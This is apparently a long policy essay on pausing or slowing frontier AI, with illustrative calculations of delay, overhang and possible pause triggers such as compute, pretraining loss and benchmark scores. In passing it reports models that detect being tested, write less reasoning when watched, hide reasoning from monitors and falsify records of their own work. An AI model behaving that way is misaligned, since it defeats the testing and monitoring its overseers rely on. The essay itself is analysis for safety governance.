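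OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra is a reason to doubt this argument. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding how good the model was at hacking, and used the time to improve security and run more safety tests. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in the tests hard to trust. It also wrote much less in its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model after the testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

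The company had spent its extra weeks on safety, as the argument for delay assumes it would. The results gave it reason to wait longer, but it did not. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, blames competition, because every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. The same pressure would affect what staff did during a longer pause. A company that expected to resume in a year would have a strong reason to assign some of its best people to the model it would train next.

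### An illustrative calculation

How much difference could more time make if people did use it well? The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are assumptions.

Suppose that without a delay, developers would have ten weeks between AI becoming able to do all AI research and the arrival of systems that nobody could control if they were misaligned. During those weeks, they would devote 7% of their effort to safety. With a delay, they would have 100 weeks, or nearly two years, and would devote 70% of their effort to safety. With ten times as long and ten times the share of effort, they would do 100 times as much safety work.

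Nobody knows how much work is needed. To represent this, suppose that the amount is equally likely to fall anywhere across six orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a tenfold step. It is then just as likely to lie between 1 and 10 units as between 100,000 and 1,000,000. If researchers do *W* units of work, and *W* lies within this range, the chance that they have done enough is

log₁₀(*W*) ÷ 6.

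Say they would do 100 units without a delay, which gives them a 2/6, or 33%, chance of being ready. With the delay they do 10,000 units, and the chance is 4/6, or 67%. A hundredfold increase adds 2/6, or 33 percentage points, from any starting point, as long as both totals are within the range.

Now suppose developers get the 100 weeks but still spend only 7% of their effort on safety. Safety work then increases tenfold, which adds 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. In this example, half the benefit of the delay comes from changing what people work on, which is why the OpenAI case matters so much for the argument.

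Greater uncertainty makes the gains smaller. If the amount of work needed could fall anywhere across twelve orders of magnitude, the hundredfold increase would add 17 points and the tenfold increase about 8.

The delay changes the outcome only if the work needed lies between the total done without the delay and the total done with it. With a starting point of 100 units and a range of six orders of magnitude, three cases are equally likely: the problem is easy enough to solve without the delay, the delay makes the difference, or even the delay is too short. People who disagree about delay often disagree about which of these cases we are in.

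The calculation probably overstates the benefit of delay in two ways. It treats ten times the effort as equivalent to ten times the time, which is false for work that has to happen in sequence. It also measures readiness rather than risk. If only half the cases in which people were unready ended in catastrophe, a gain of 33 points in readiness would lower the risk by about 17 points. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out what researchers could learn before the ten weeks began, and an early delay would also give them more time for that.

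### When more time is worth less, and when it is worth more

In this example, every tenfold increase in total work adds the same amount to the chance of being ready. If the share of effort stays fixed and each year produces the same amount of work, each further year adds less than the one before because it increases the total by a smaller proportion. Going from one year to two adds 5 percentage points, while going from nine to ten adds about 0.8.

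Carlsmith expects diminishing returns in practice too. He thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment, because researchers would pick the easiest gains first. He estimates that waiting remains worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least a threshold amount, which is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point depending on which costs of delay one counts. He finds reductions that large quite easy to believe for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Even if every failure to be ready ends in catastrophe, the reduction from the tenth year in the illustrative example falls within this range, so whether that year would be worth having depends on how one weighs the costs.

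Later years can instead be worth more than earlier ones when people have to solve several problems and failure on any of them is fatal. Suppose there are three independent problems, perhaps alignment, security, and stopping rivals from building something dangerous. With no delay, researchers have a 20% chance of solving each one, and each extra year cuts the remaining chance of failure for each problem by a quarter. These numbers are also illustrative.

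| Years of delay | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 6% |
| 2 | 55% | 17% |
| 3 | 66% | 29% |
| 4 | 75% | 42% |

For a single problem, the first year adds 20 points and the fourth adds 8. For all three together, the first year adds less than 6 points and the fourth nearly 13, because early progress on one problem helps little while the other two remain unsolved. After the fourth year, the yearly gains for all three together also begin to shrink. Their earlier growth would be weaker if the problems were related and solving one helped with the others.

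The benefit of a delay can also rise suddenly once the delay is long enough to finish a particular project. For example, the equipment that would let the United States and China monitor each other's data centres would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. If it took 18 months, a one-year pause would end before the equipment was ready, while a two-year pause would allow an agreement that relied on this monitoring.

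If the returns to delay diminish from the start, even a short delay is worthwhile, and a long one may not be much better. If they increase for several years, people who get only one year may be disappointed and conclude that delay doesn't work. We can't tell from the available evidence which pattern is closer to the truth, because nobody has yet delayed frontier AI development by a year and measured the effect on risk.

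### If alignment is easy

Some people accept that the dangers are real and could come soon, but expect ordinary progress in alignment and security to deal with them. In the illustrative example, this means that the work needed is less than researchers would do without a delay. If they are right, extra years would not change the outcome and would only postpone the benefits of AI.

Such a person could be right. Delay also can't reduce the risk by more than the risk there was to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe is 4%, a delay that halved it would lower it by only two percentage points. Carlsmith supports being able to slow down, but he criticises advocates who talk as though delay would be worth it even if the risk were 1% or less, and however slowly safety research was moving.

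Rejecting a delay because alignment is easy would require knowing beforehand that it is. Well-informed people looking at the same models can disagree widely about this, as Karnofsky's own range of 10% to 90% suggests. If the optimists were right, a threshold pause would cause little delay, since developers could show that their models were safe and carry on. But if researchers could align a model and had no reliable way to prove it, developers might have to wait a long time for permission they deserved.

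### If only a long halt would help

Other people think alignment is so hard that an extra year or two would barely matter. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, two more years of work with those methods would bring researchers little closer to a solution, and the remedy is to stop development for a long time.

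Carlsmith writes that someone pessimistic enough about current AI systems, or worried enough that alignment research would make them more capable, might not want researchers to do conventional alignment work during a halt. Instead, the world could give up on advanced AI altogether, or develop ways to enhance human abilities and have the enhanced people work on the problem. Either course would take longer than a year or two. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider the necessary effort impossible. Carlsmith recounts that they point to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion dollars in today's money.

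Carlsmith disagrees that safety advocates should put nearly everything into stopping AI. He doubts that any halt could last for decades, because many countries might eventually be able to build dangerous AI, governments change their minds, and inspectors can find data centres much more easily than secret research on algorithms. He thinks a large group of determined countries could probably gain a few years. If a few years are all that can be gained, the best use of them would be learning to align real systems, including the AI systems that might do most of the later research.

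Someone who thinks the problem is very hard can still want a short delay. Lifland thinks a year or two is too little but wants a pause anyway, as a step towards an international agreement. On that view, the first year is valuable mainly because it might lead to further years of delay, and it would lose much of that value if the negotiations failed.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree less about how much an extra year would help than their essays suggest. If two years cut the risk from 40% to 20%, for example, Amodei would be right that the time had greatly reduced it, even though the remaining risk would be far from very small, as Lifland says.

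## When to slow down: early, late, and the problem of catching up

If the world could slow AI development by only one year, it would have to choose when. Slowing down soon leaves more room for error, while slowing down just before human-level AI gives researchers better systems to study. The timing also affects how much the slowdown delays human-level AI, because developers may catch up afterwards.

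### Why a late year may be worth more

Amodei compares the 2023 models with bacteria because, in his view, they couldn't act coherently as agents in the world and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Anyone who wanted to find out why an AI system deceives its developers had almost nothing to examine then. By the summer of 2026, researchers could study agents that had falsified records of their own work.

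Shah gave several reasons in 2023 for pausing later, when models reach a threshold. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to work with. People would have learned from using such models about misuse and social effects that are hard to predict by reasoning alone. The evidence of danger would also be easier to see, so governments should be more willing to pause and to keep the pause in place. For this reason he expected a later pause to last longer, though he was very unsure.

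He also thought developers would find it harder to catch up after a late pause, because progress would have slowed by then. So far progress has sped up instead, judging by what Amodei has seen since the summer of 2026.

Another benefit of waiting is that AI can help with safety research. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI systems can do a lot of this research but can't yet take power from people. Extra time is especially useful at this stage because AI systems can help produce far more research each month than human scientists could alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also advises pausing late and briefly.

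The best time to slow down may begin well before human-level AI. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, one researcher used to think that AI able to make safety research ten times faster would be so capable that it might well take over, but now thinks much weaker systems could provide that speedup. Researchers who run experiments spend a lot of effort on routine tasks, which moderately capable agents could do without having great ideas of their own. If that is right, a pause before AI reaches human level can bring much of the benefit of a late pause.

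### The case for stopping early

Waiting for better models before pausing makes sense only if people can still stop later. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that stopping will get harder. AI that could do most jobs as well as skilled people would be worth a huge amount of money, so people would be most tempted to continue when they most needed to stop. Secret research would also be harder to catch. If one person with the latest model can do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors have much less to look for.

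Michael Dickens also doubts that AI would help safety research as much as capabilities research. AI tends to be best at tasks where success is easy to measure, and improvement at mathematics is much easier to measure than trustworthiness. This matters a great deal before a pause, because developers who wait for useful AI assistants will also use them to speed up capabilities research, but less during a strict pause, when that research would be off limits.

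Some people want the most careful company to stay ahead for as long as possible, then use its lead to work on safety at the last minute. Dickens doesn't expect anyone in that position to judge the risk rationally. Pausing would certainly lose the company profits, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway, whereas continuing might or might not kill everyone. This would push the company's leaders towards believing that the risk was small. OpenAI went ahead when it faced a milder version of this choice with GPT-6 Astra.

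Human-level AI could also change society so much that old plans no longer apply, and Dickens thinks it is risky to rely on a plan that starts only after such a change. But he admits that if AI takes many people's jobs, public anger could make a pause politically easier than it is today.

People may also pass the danger point without noticing. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger compares AI development to a train heading for a cliff in fog. In *Stop AI Now* (2026), he argues that a last-minute stop would work only if people knew where the cliff was, braked before reaching it, and made sure nobody disabled the brakes first. He isn't optimistic about any of these. Steady trends on benchmarks give little reassurance, since the benchmarks don't measure what people care about, and somebody might discover a much better learning algorithm. Testers also concentrate on dangers they can name,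 such as cyberattacks, but AI could cause harm in ways they haven't foreseen, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing how it will happen.

Arranging a pause also takes time. Krueger expects that the United States would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and then persuade other countries to join. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, points out in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that AI would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime. She also argues that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a first pause would prove them wrong and leave arrangements in place for another.

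Some of Grace's readers disagreed. One thought the US government could get about 80% of the way to a pause by telling the big American companies to stop and working out the details later, and took recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model as a sign that it can act fast. This is plausible for a domestic order, but the slowest part, an agreement with China, would still remain. Another reader argued from Covid that although governments learned a lot from their first lockdowns, opponents had years to organise, so a second round might be harder. A pause in AI research would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown did, but it could still discredit the idea of pausing if China caught up during it, or if the public didn't see that it had averted any danger.

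Recursive self-improvement strengthens both the case for a late pause and the worry that people will miss the moment. Suppose Carlsmith's sweet spot covers as much progress as developers used to make in a year. If progress doubles in speed, as METR found it has at Anthropic, the sweet spot lasts six months. At ten times the speed, it lasts about five weeks. An extra year at that stage would give people more than ten times as long for the most useful safety work. But nobody could negotiate a treaty in five weeks. A government that wanted to stop late would have to settle the terms and prepare to enforce them long before, and Dickens warns that by the time it had done so, "as soon as possible" might already mean human level.

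### Overhang

A pause delays AI progress by less than its own length if developers catch up afterwards. This can happen because of overhang, the unused potential that builds up during the pause, such as chips that companies aren't allowed to use for large training runs and algorithms that nobody has tried at full scale. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once.

Effective computing power is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose that hardware grows 4-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms grows 6-fold. Effective computing power would then grow 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year, and 24 × 24 = 576-fold over two years.

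Now suppose that governments forbid larger training runs for two years. Hardware stays where it was, but researchers keep improving algorithms, which become 6 × 6 = 36 times as efficient. The first big training run after the pause therefore has 36 times the effective computing power of the last one before it. At the normal pace of 24-fold a year, that much growth would take

log 36 ÷ log 24 = 1.13 years.

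Developers recover 1.13 of the two lost years (56%) as soon as they can train a new model, which leaves about 0.9 years of delay.

The result changes a lot with what people go on doing during the pause.

| During the two-year pause | Jump on release | Share of the delay recovered at once | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms both stop | None | 0% | 2 years |
| Hardware stops, algorithms improve at half speed | 6-fold | 28% | 1.4 years |
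| Hardware stops, algorithms improve at full speed | 36-fold | 56% | 0.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms both accumulate | 576-fold | 100% | None |

In the last case, companies keep buying chips at the usual rate but don't use them for large training runs. A model that would have appeared during the two-year pause still arrives late, but soon after the pause ends, AI is as capable as it would have been without it.

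All the inputs are assumptions, including the growth rates of 4-fold and 6-fold a year, that capability depends only on effective computing power, and that progress returns to its old pace afterwards. If algorithms improved only 3-fold a year, developers would recover 44% of the delay, and about 1.1 years would remain. If AI systems doing research doubled the speed of work on algorithms, so that efficiency grew 36-fold a year with or without a pause, developers would recover 72%, and less than seven months would remain. A government therefore gains less from restricting only large training runs when AI improves algorithms faster.

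Research on algorithms would probably slow somewhat by itself, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at the largest scale. Limiting the computing power companies use for experiments would slow it further. An exemption for safety work could undo part of this. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* warns that some alignment research also makes AI more capable, so regulators couldn't exempt all of it forever.

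The 0.9-year delay applies only if human-level AI was more than 1.13 years away when the pause began. If it was six months away, it would arrive after two years instead, a delay of 18 months. But the first new model would go past human level by more than seven months of normal progress, and nobody would have been able to test anything in between. A pause just before human-level AI can therefore gain more time than an earlier one but end in a much more dangerous jump, unless the authorities make developers resume in small steps.

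### Belrose's argument against a pause

Jumps like this are a large part of why the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposes pausing. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment to sudden gains in capability. As long as each system is only a little more powerful than the last, developers can see what it does wrong, correct it, and use well-tested older systems to help. After a sudden gain, they may face an AI much smarter than both them and all the AIs they trust. Belrose expected progress to be gradual if governments left it alone, because each further improvement takes much more computing power than the one before. A pause that let chips pile up could turn this gradual progress into a sudden jump.

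Belrose also argued that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers need to test their ideas on new models and adjust. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and spent most of their time on theory. In her view, that work revealed very little about how to align powerful AI and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She feared another period like this if governments confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

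She distinguished the pause its supporters would design from the one governments would probably adopt. She predicted that the real one would leave out important countries, so less cautious developers could gain ground. It would also leave out hardware research, because chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. She expected governments to lift the pause in a hurry as other countries caught up, although they could do it gradually. Even a worldwide pause would not satisfy her, because she thinks a global authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

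The campaign group PauseAI answers her in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It calls overhang a serious concern but thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. The pause it proposes would cover relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, and would last until people knew how to build AI safely. Regulators could still approve particular training runs so researchers could learn from bigger models.

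A pause on those terms would avoid much of what Belrose describes. But she was arguing about the pause that governments are likely to adopt, and PauseAI itself expects a political compromise that might be worse than no pause. It also concedes that limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce than limits on computing power. In the two-year example, better algorithms let developers catch up even when the hardware limit holds perfectly.

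Cheaper chips would undermine a short pause less than you might expect from Belrose's large numbers. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows to only about 1.7 times as much after two years. Including that growth in the example would reduce the remaining delay from 0.9 years to 0.7. Companies could undermine a short pause more by building data centres to serve customers and switching them to training the day it ended.

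Two of her premises also look weaker than they did in 2023. Researchers limited to the models of late 2026 would have plenty of bad behaviour to study, so a pause now would not return them to the conditions before GPT-3. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, so progress might not be gradual even without a pause. Her warning about a badly designed pause that ends suddenly still applies, perhaps more than before, because AI could help developers find better algorithms during the pause.

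A slowdown would lessen the problem of catching up. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) recommends slowing progress rather than halting it. Researchers would keep getting slightly stronger models to study, and developers would apply new algorithms as they found them instead of saving up two years of ideas for one training run. Developers could still accumulate chips, though, and use them all at once if the slowdown ended suddenly.

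### Is it better to hurry now?

Some people have used overhang as an argument for moving faster. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for human-level AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early arrival would leave less spare computing power for it to use in a sudden leap. A reader noted that Altman later tried to raise money for making AI chips. That would increase the supply of computing power, which seems hard to reconcile with worrying about an overhang.

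The AI safety company Conjecture objected to this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). To use up an overhang, someone has to find out what existing models can do, which itself advances capabilities. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step in writing. For a few years only a small circle of enthusiasts knew about it. Once it became widely known, companies trained their models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable.

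Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views Conjecture had criticised, replied with a break-even rule. One of Altman's readers quoted it as the best argument for Altman's position. Suppose faster progress today leaves people one year less to prepare. Later progress will then be somewhat slower, because developers have already made some of the easy gains, and people might get half a year back. If a later year is twice as useful as a year now, the gain and the loss cancel out.

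An early pause reverses this exchange. People gain a year now and lose part of it later, when developers catch up. If developers recover a share *r* of the delay, and a later year is worth *v* times as much as a year now, the net gain from each year of pause is

1 − *r* × *v*.

The gain is zero when *v* = 1 ÷ *r*. With Christiano's figures, *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, so the gain is zero. In the worked example, *r* is 0.56, so the pause helps only if a later year is worth less than about 1.8 times a year now. If work on algorithms ran at half speed, *r* would be 0.28, and the pause would help if a later year were worth less than about 3.5 times a year now.

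The rule counts only time for preparation, leaving out the danger of the jump itself and the chance that a country or company loses its lead. It also depends on *v*, which nobody has measured. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller. A ratio of ten would have made faster progress in 2023 look beneficial. Yet he believed faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about the time of GPT-3, so his judgement must have rested on a much smaller ratio or on other considerations.

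The value of *v* has probably fallen since then. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models, a year now must be much closer in value to a later year than a year in 2023 was. A pause that also slowed work on algorithms could then pass the test fairly easily. One that stopped only large training runs would be less certain to pass, because stronger AI assistants could easily make a later year twice as productive.

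## What should trigger a pause

A threshold pause requires a choice of what to measure and what level should trigger the pause. Most proposals use one of five measures. Developers can know some of these before they train a model, but those are poor guides to how dangerous the model will be. More direct measures of danger are usually available only once the model exists.

| Possible trigger | What people measure | When they can know it |
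|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training, from the developer's plans |
| Pretraining loss | How well the model predicts unseen text | Roughly in advance, exactly during and after the first stage of training |
| Combined benchmark score | General ability across many tests | Mostly after training |
| Tests of specific dangerous abilities | Whether the model can do, or help someone do, a particular harmful thing | After training, and the most thorough tests are slow |
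| Acceleration of AI research | How much faster models improve because AI does some of the work | After several models, from months of company records |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer has to reserve the chips, so it knows the approximate total before training starts, and a limit on compute can therefore stop a model before anyone builds it. Inspectors could check the developer's figures against how many chips ran and for how long.

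California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to define a frontier model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company that crosses this threshold takes on safety duties but doesn't have to stop. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in several countries were assuming AI advances mainly through ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers.

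On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish concluded that a law with 10²⁶ as its only test can miss very capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he wants lawmakers also to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer that put no limits on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. A law that covered only larger runs might then never apply to that developer.

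Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. But the lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Shah assumed in 2023, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. If it falls by five-sixths, the cut offsets about 15 months. Each cut would also cover more weak, inefficiently trained models.

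Companies can get around a compute limit by moving work out of the training run it measures. Kaplan says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A company could use large amounts of compute for these and keep the final run below the limit. As with a pause on large training runs, only a limit on research compute would prevent this.

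The disclosure also complicates international agreements. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has governments publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors will be watching every group of computers large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than people thought, a secret project is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" of the Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computation. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could bring that down to about 10²⁶. Inspectors would still have groups of computers to look for, but a secret project could use a smaller group each year.

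### How to calculate pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Perplexity is another way to express it.

1. Take text that the model has never seen, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. At each point, record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
3. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign. A certain and correct prediction scores 0, and worse predictions score more.
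4. Average these numbers. The result is the loss, or log-perplexity.
5. Raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power to get the perplexity.

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model did as well as someone guessing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

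The text must be new to the model, because a model that had memorised it would look intelligent. OpenAI uses its own private code, which staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* call a very good test set because they know it is not on the internet.

Developers can measure loss repeatedly during pretraining and forecast it, since it tends to fall smoothly as they add compute. A loss limit therefore gives some warning before reinforcement learning begins.

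### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for loss as a shared safety measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He published the losses of OpenAI's models, although this would help competitors. GPT-3.5 had a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. Powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI's staff had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and at about 0.76 a model suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results.

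If Pachocki uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and thinks testers may not be looking for them. OpenAI is already close to that range. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased November model. Another drop of that size would take the next model to about 0.70.

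He proposed that developers agree on a series of limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross the first until they can understand and monitor AI to a definite standard. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

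He considers this urgent because AI has made a run of discoveries in mathematics, and he thinks it could do the same in pretraining as early as 2027. He also thinks alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't improve fast enough to match. Such a jump might not show up in a count of how many researchers AI has replaced, but it would show up in pretraining loss.

Pachocki conceded several weaknesses, including that companies measure loss on different texts and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set and tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. According to Mowshowitz, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other companies might need to report loss per byte of text. They would also need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

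Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable, so this floor is above zero, and the same drop in loss removes a larger share of the avoidable error as a model gets closer to it. Suppose the floor is 0.60. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 then removes 38% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same drop removes only 13%. A company could not tell from the loss alone how much of the avoidable error its next step would remove.

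Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the post and called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. The AI researcher Toby Ord worried that the sharp fall in OpenAI's losses during 2026 might be an artefact of how it measures them. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious difficulty for anyone choosing the first limit, because a limit based on past models can reflect only the losses at which earlier abilities surprised people.

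### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published the losses of Anthropic's models in return. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it is a poor basis for a limit.

His first reason is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

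| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. An agreement to stop at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, according to 机器之心, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

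Loss can also fall faster without a similar speedup in capabilities, so a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. According to 机器之心, METR found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026, with no comparable acceleration in its capability scores.

Kaplan's second reason is that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text differ from what the model was trained to expect. Each would make the measured loss worse without necessarily weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse capability score, by contrast, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. Even if no company intends fraud, a limit on loss gives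 engineers a reason to prefer whichever method makes the measured loss worse.

Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments in reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intense training teaches the model to pursue it.

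Kaplan supports this with results from automated alignment audits, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The score falls as the underlying pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which Kaplan notes and which may partly explain its low score. The comparison also leaves out the case he fears, a small pretrained model that a company has trained much more heavily with reinforcement learning.

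OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan accepts this but replies that companies can also build stronger monitors as models improve. Pachocki doubts that monitors would keep pace.

A loss limit might still slow companies down. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) argues that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would have to rely on this less efficient method. But Kaplan's table shows how much reinforcement learning achieved between GPT-4o and o3, so it would be rash to rely on its inefficiency to hold companies back.

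The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already written that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and he never proposed it as the only measure. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. His figures rule out a limit based on loss alone, but they are compatible with requiring a company to stop and run more tests when its loss falls unusually far.

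### A combined benchmark score

A single benchmark soon stops being useful as a threshold for a pause. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad exam, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answers. Two models near that ceiling may have the same score even if they differ greatly in ability.

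Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built its index to avoid this. The index uses a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. In simplified form, the share of a benchmark that a model gets right is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*A* − *D*))),

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* sets how sharply success rises with ability. When the two are equal, the model should get half the benchmark right. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as old ones fill up, and the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that they can score a model that has taken only some of the tests.

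The index reflects progress that pretraining loss does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

The score comes late, however, and is imprecise. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.55 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71, but the second score's uncertainty range is 158.95 to 164.88. A limit of 160 would fall within both models' ranges, so the developer could argue that either model was below it.

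A general score may also fail to reflect a dangerous ability. If a model improved greatly at designing viruses but hardly at all at everything else, its index would barely rise. Companies have some freedom in how they run the tests too. For his comparison, Kaplan tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the form the public can use. A company that wanted a low score could test its model with little time to think and few tools, then use it with more of both. Regulators would have to set the test conditions and check that companies followed them.

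They would also have to choose whose index to use. Anthropic's version relies mostly on its own unpublished benchmarks, and according to the *Epoch AI* notes, its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A legal limit would need tests that every company could take but none could train on.

### Tests of specific dangerous abilities

Testing for the danger itself is more direct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. If those with help succeed much more often, the model has made an attack easier. The company that developed the model decides in advance how large an effect it would consider intolerable and what it will do if it finds one.

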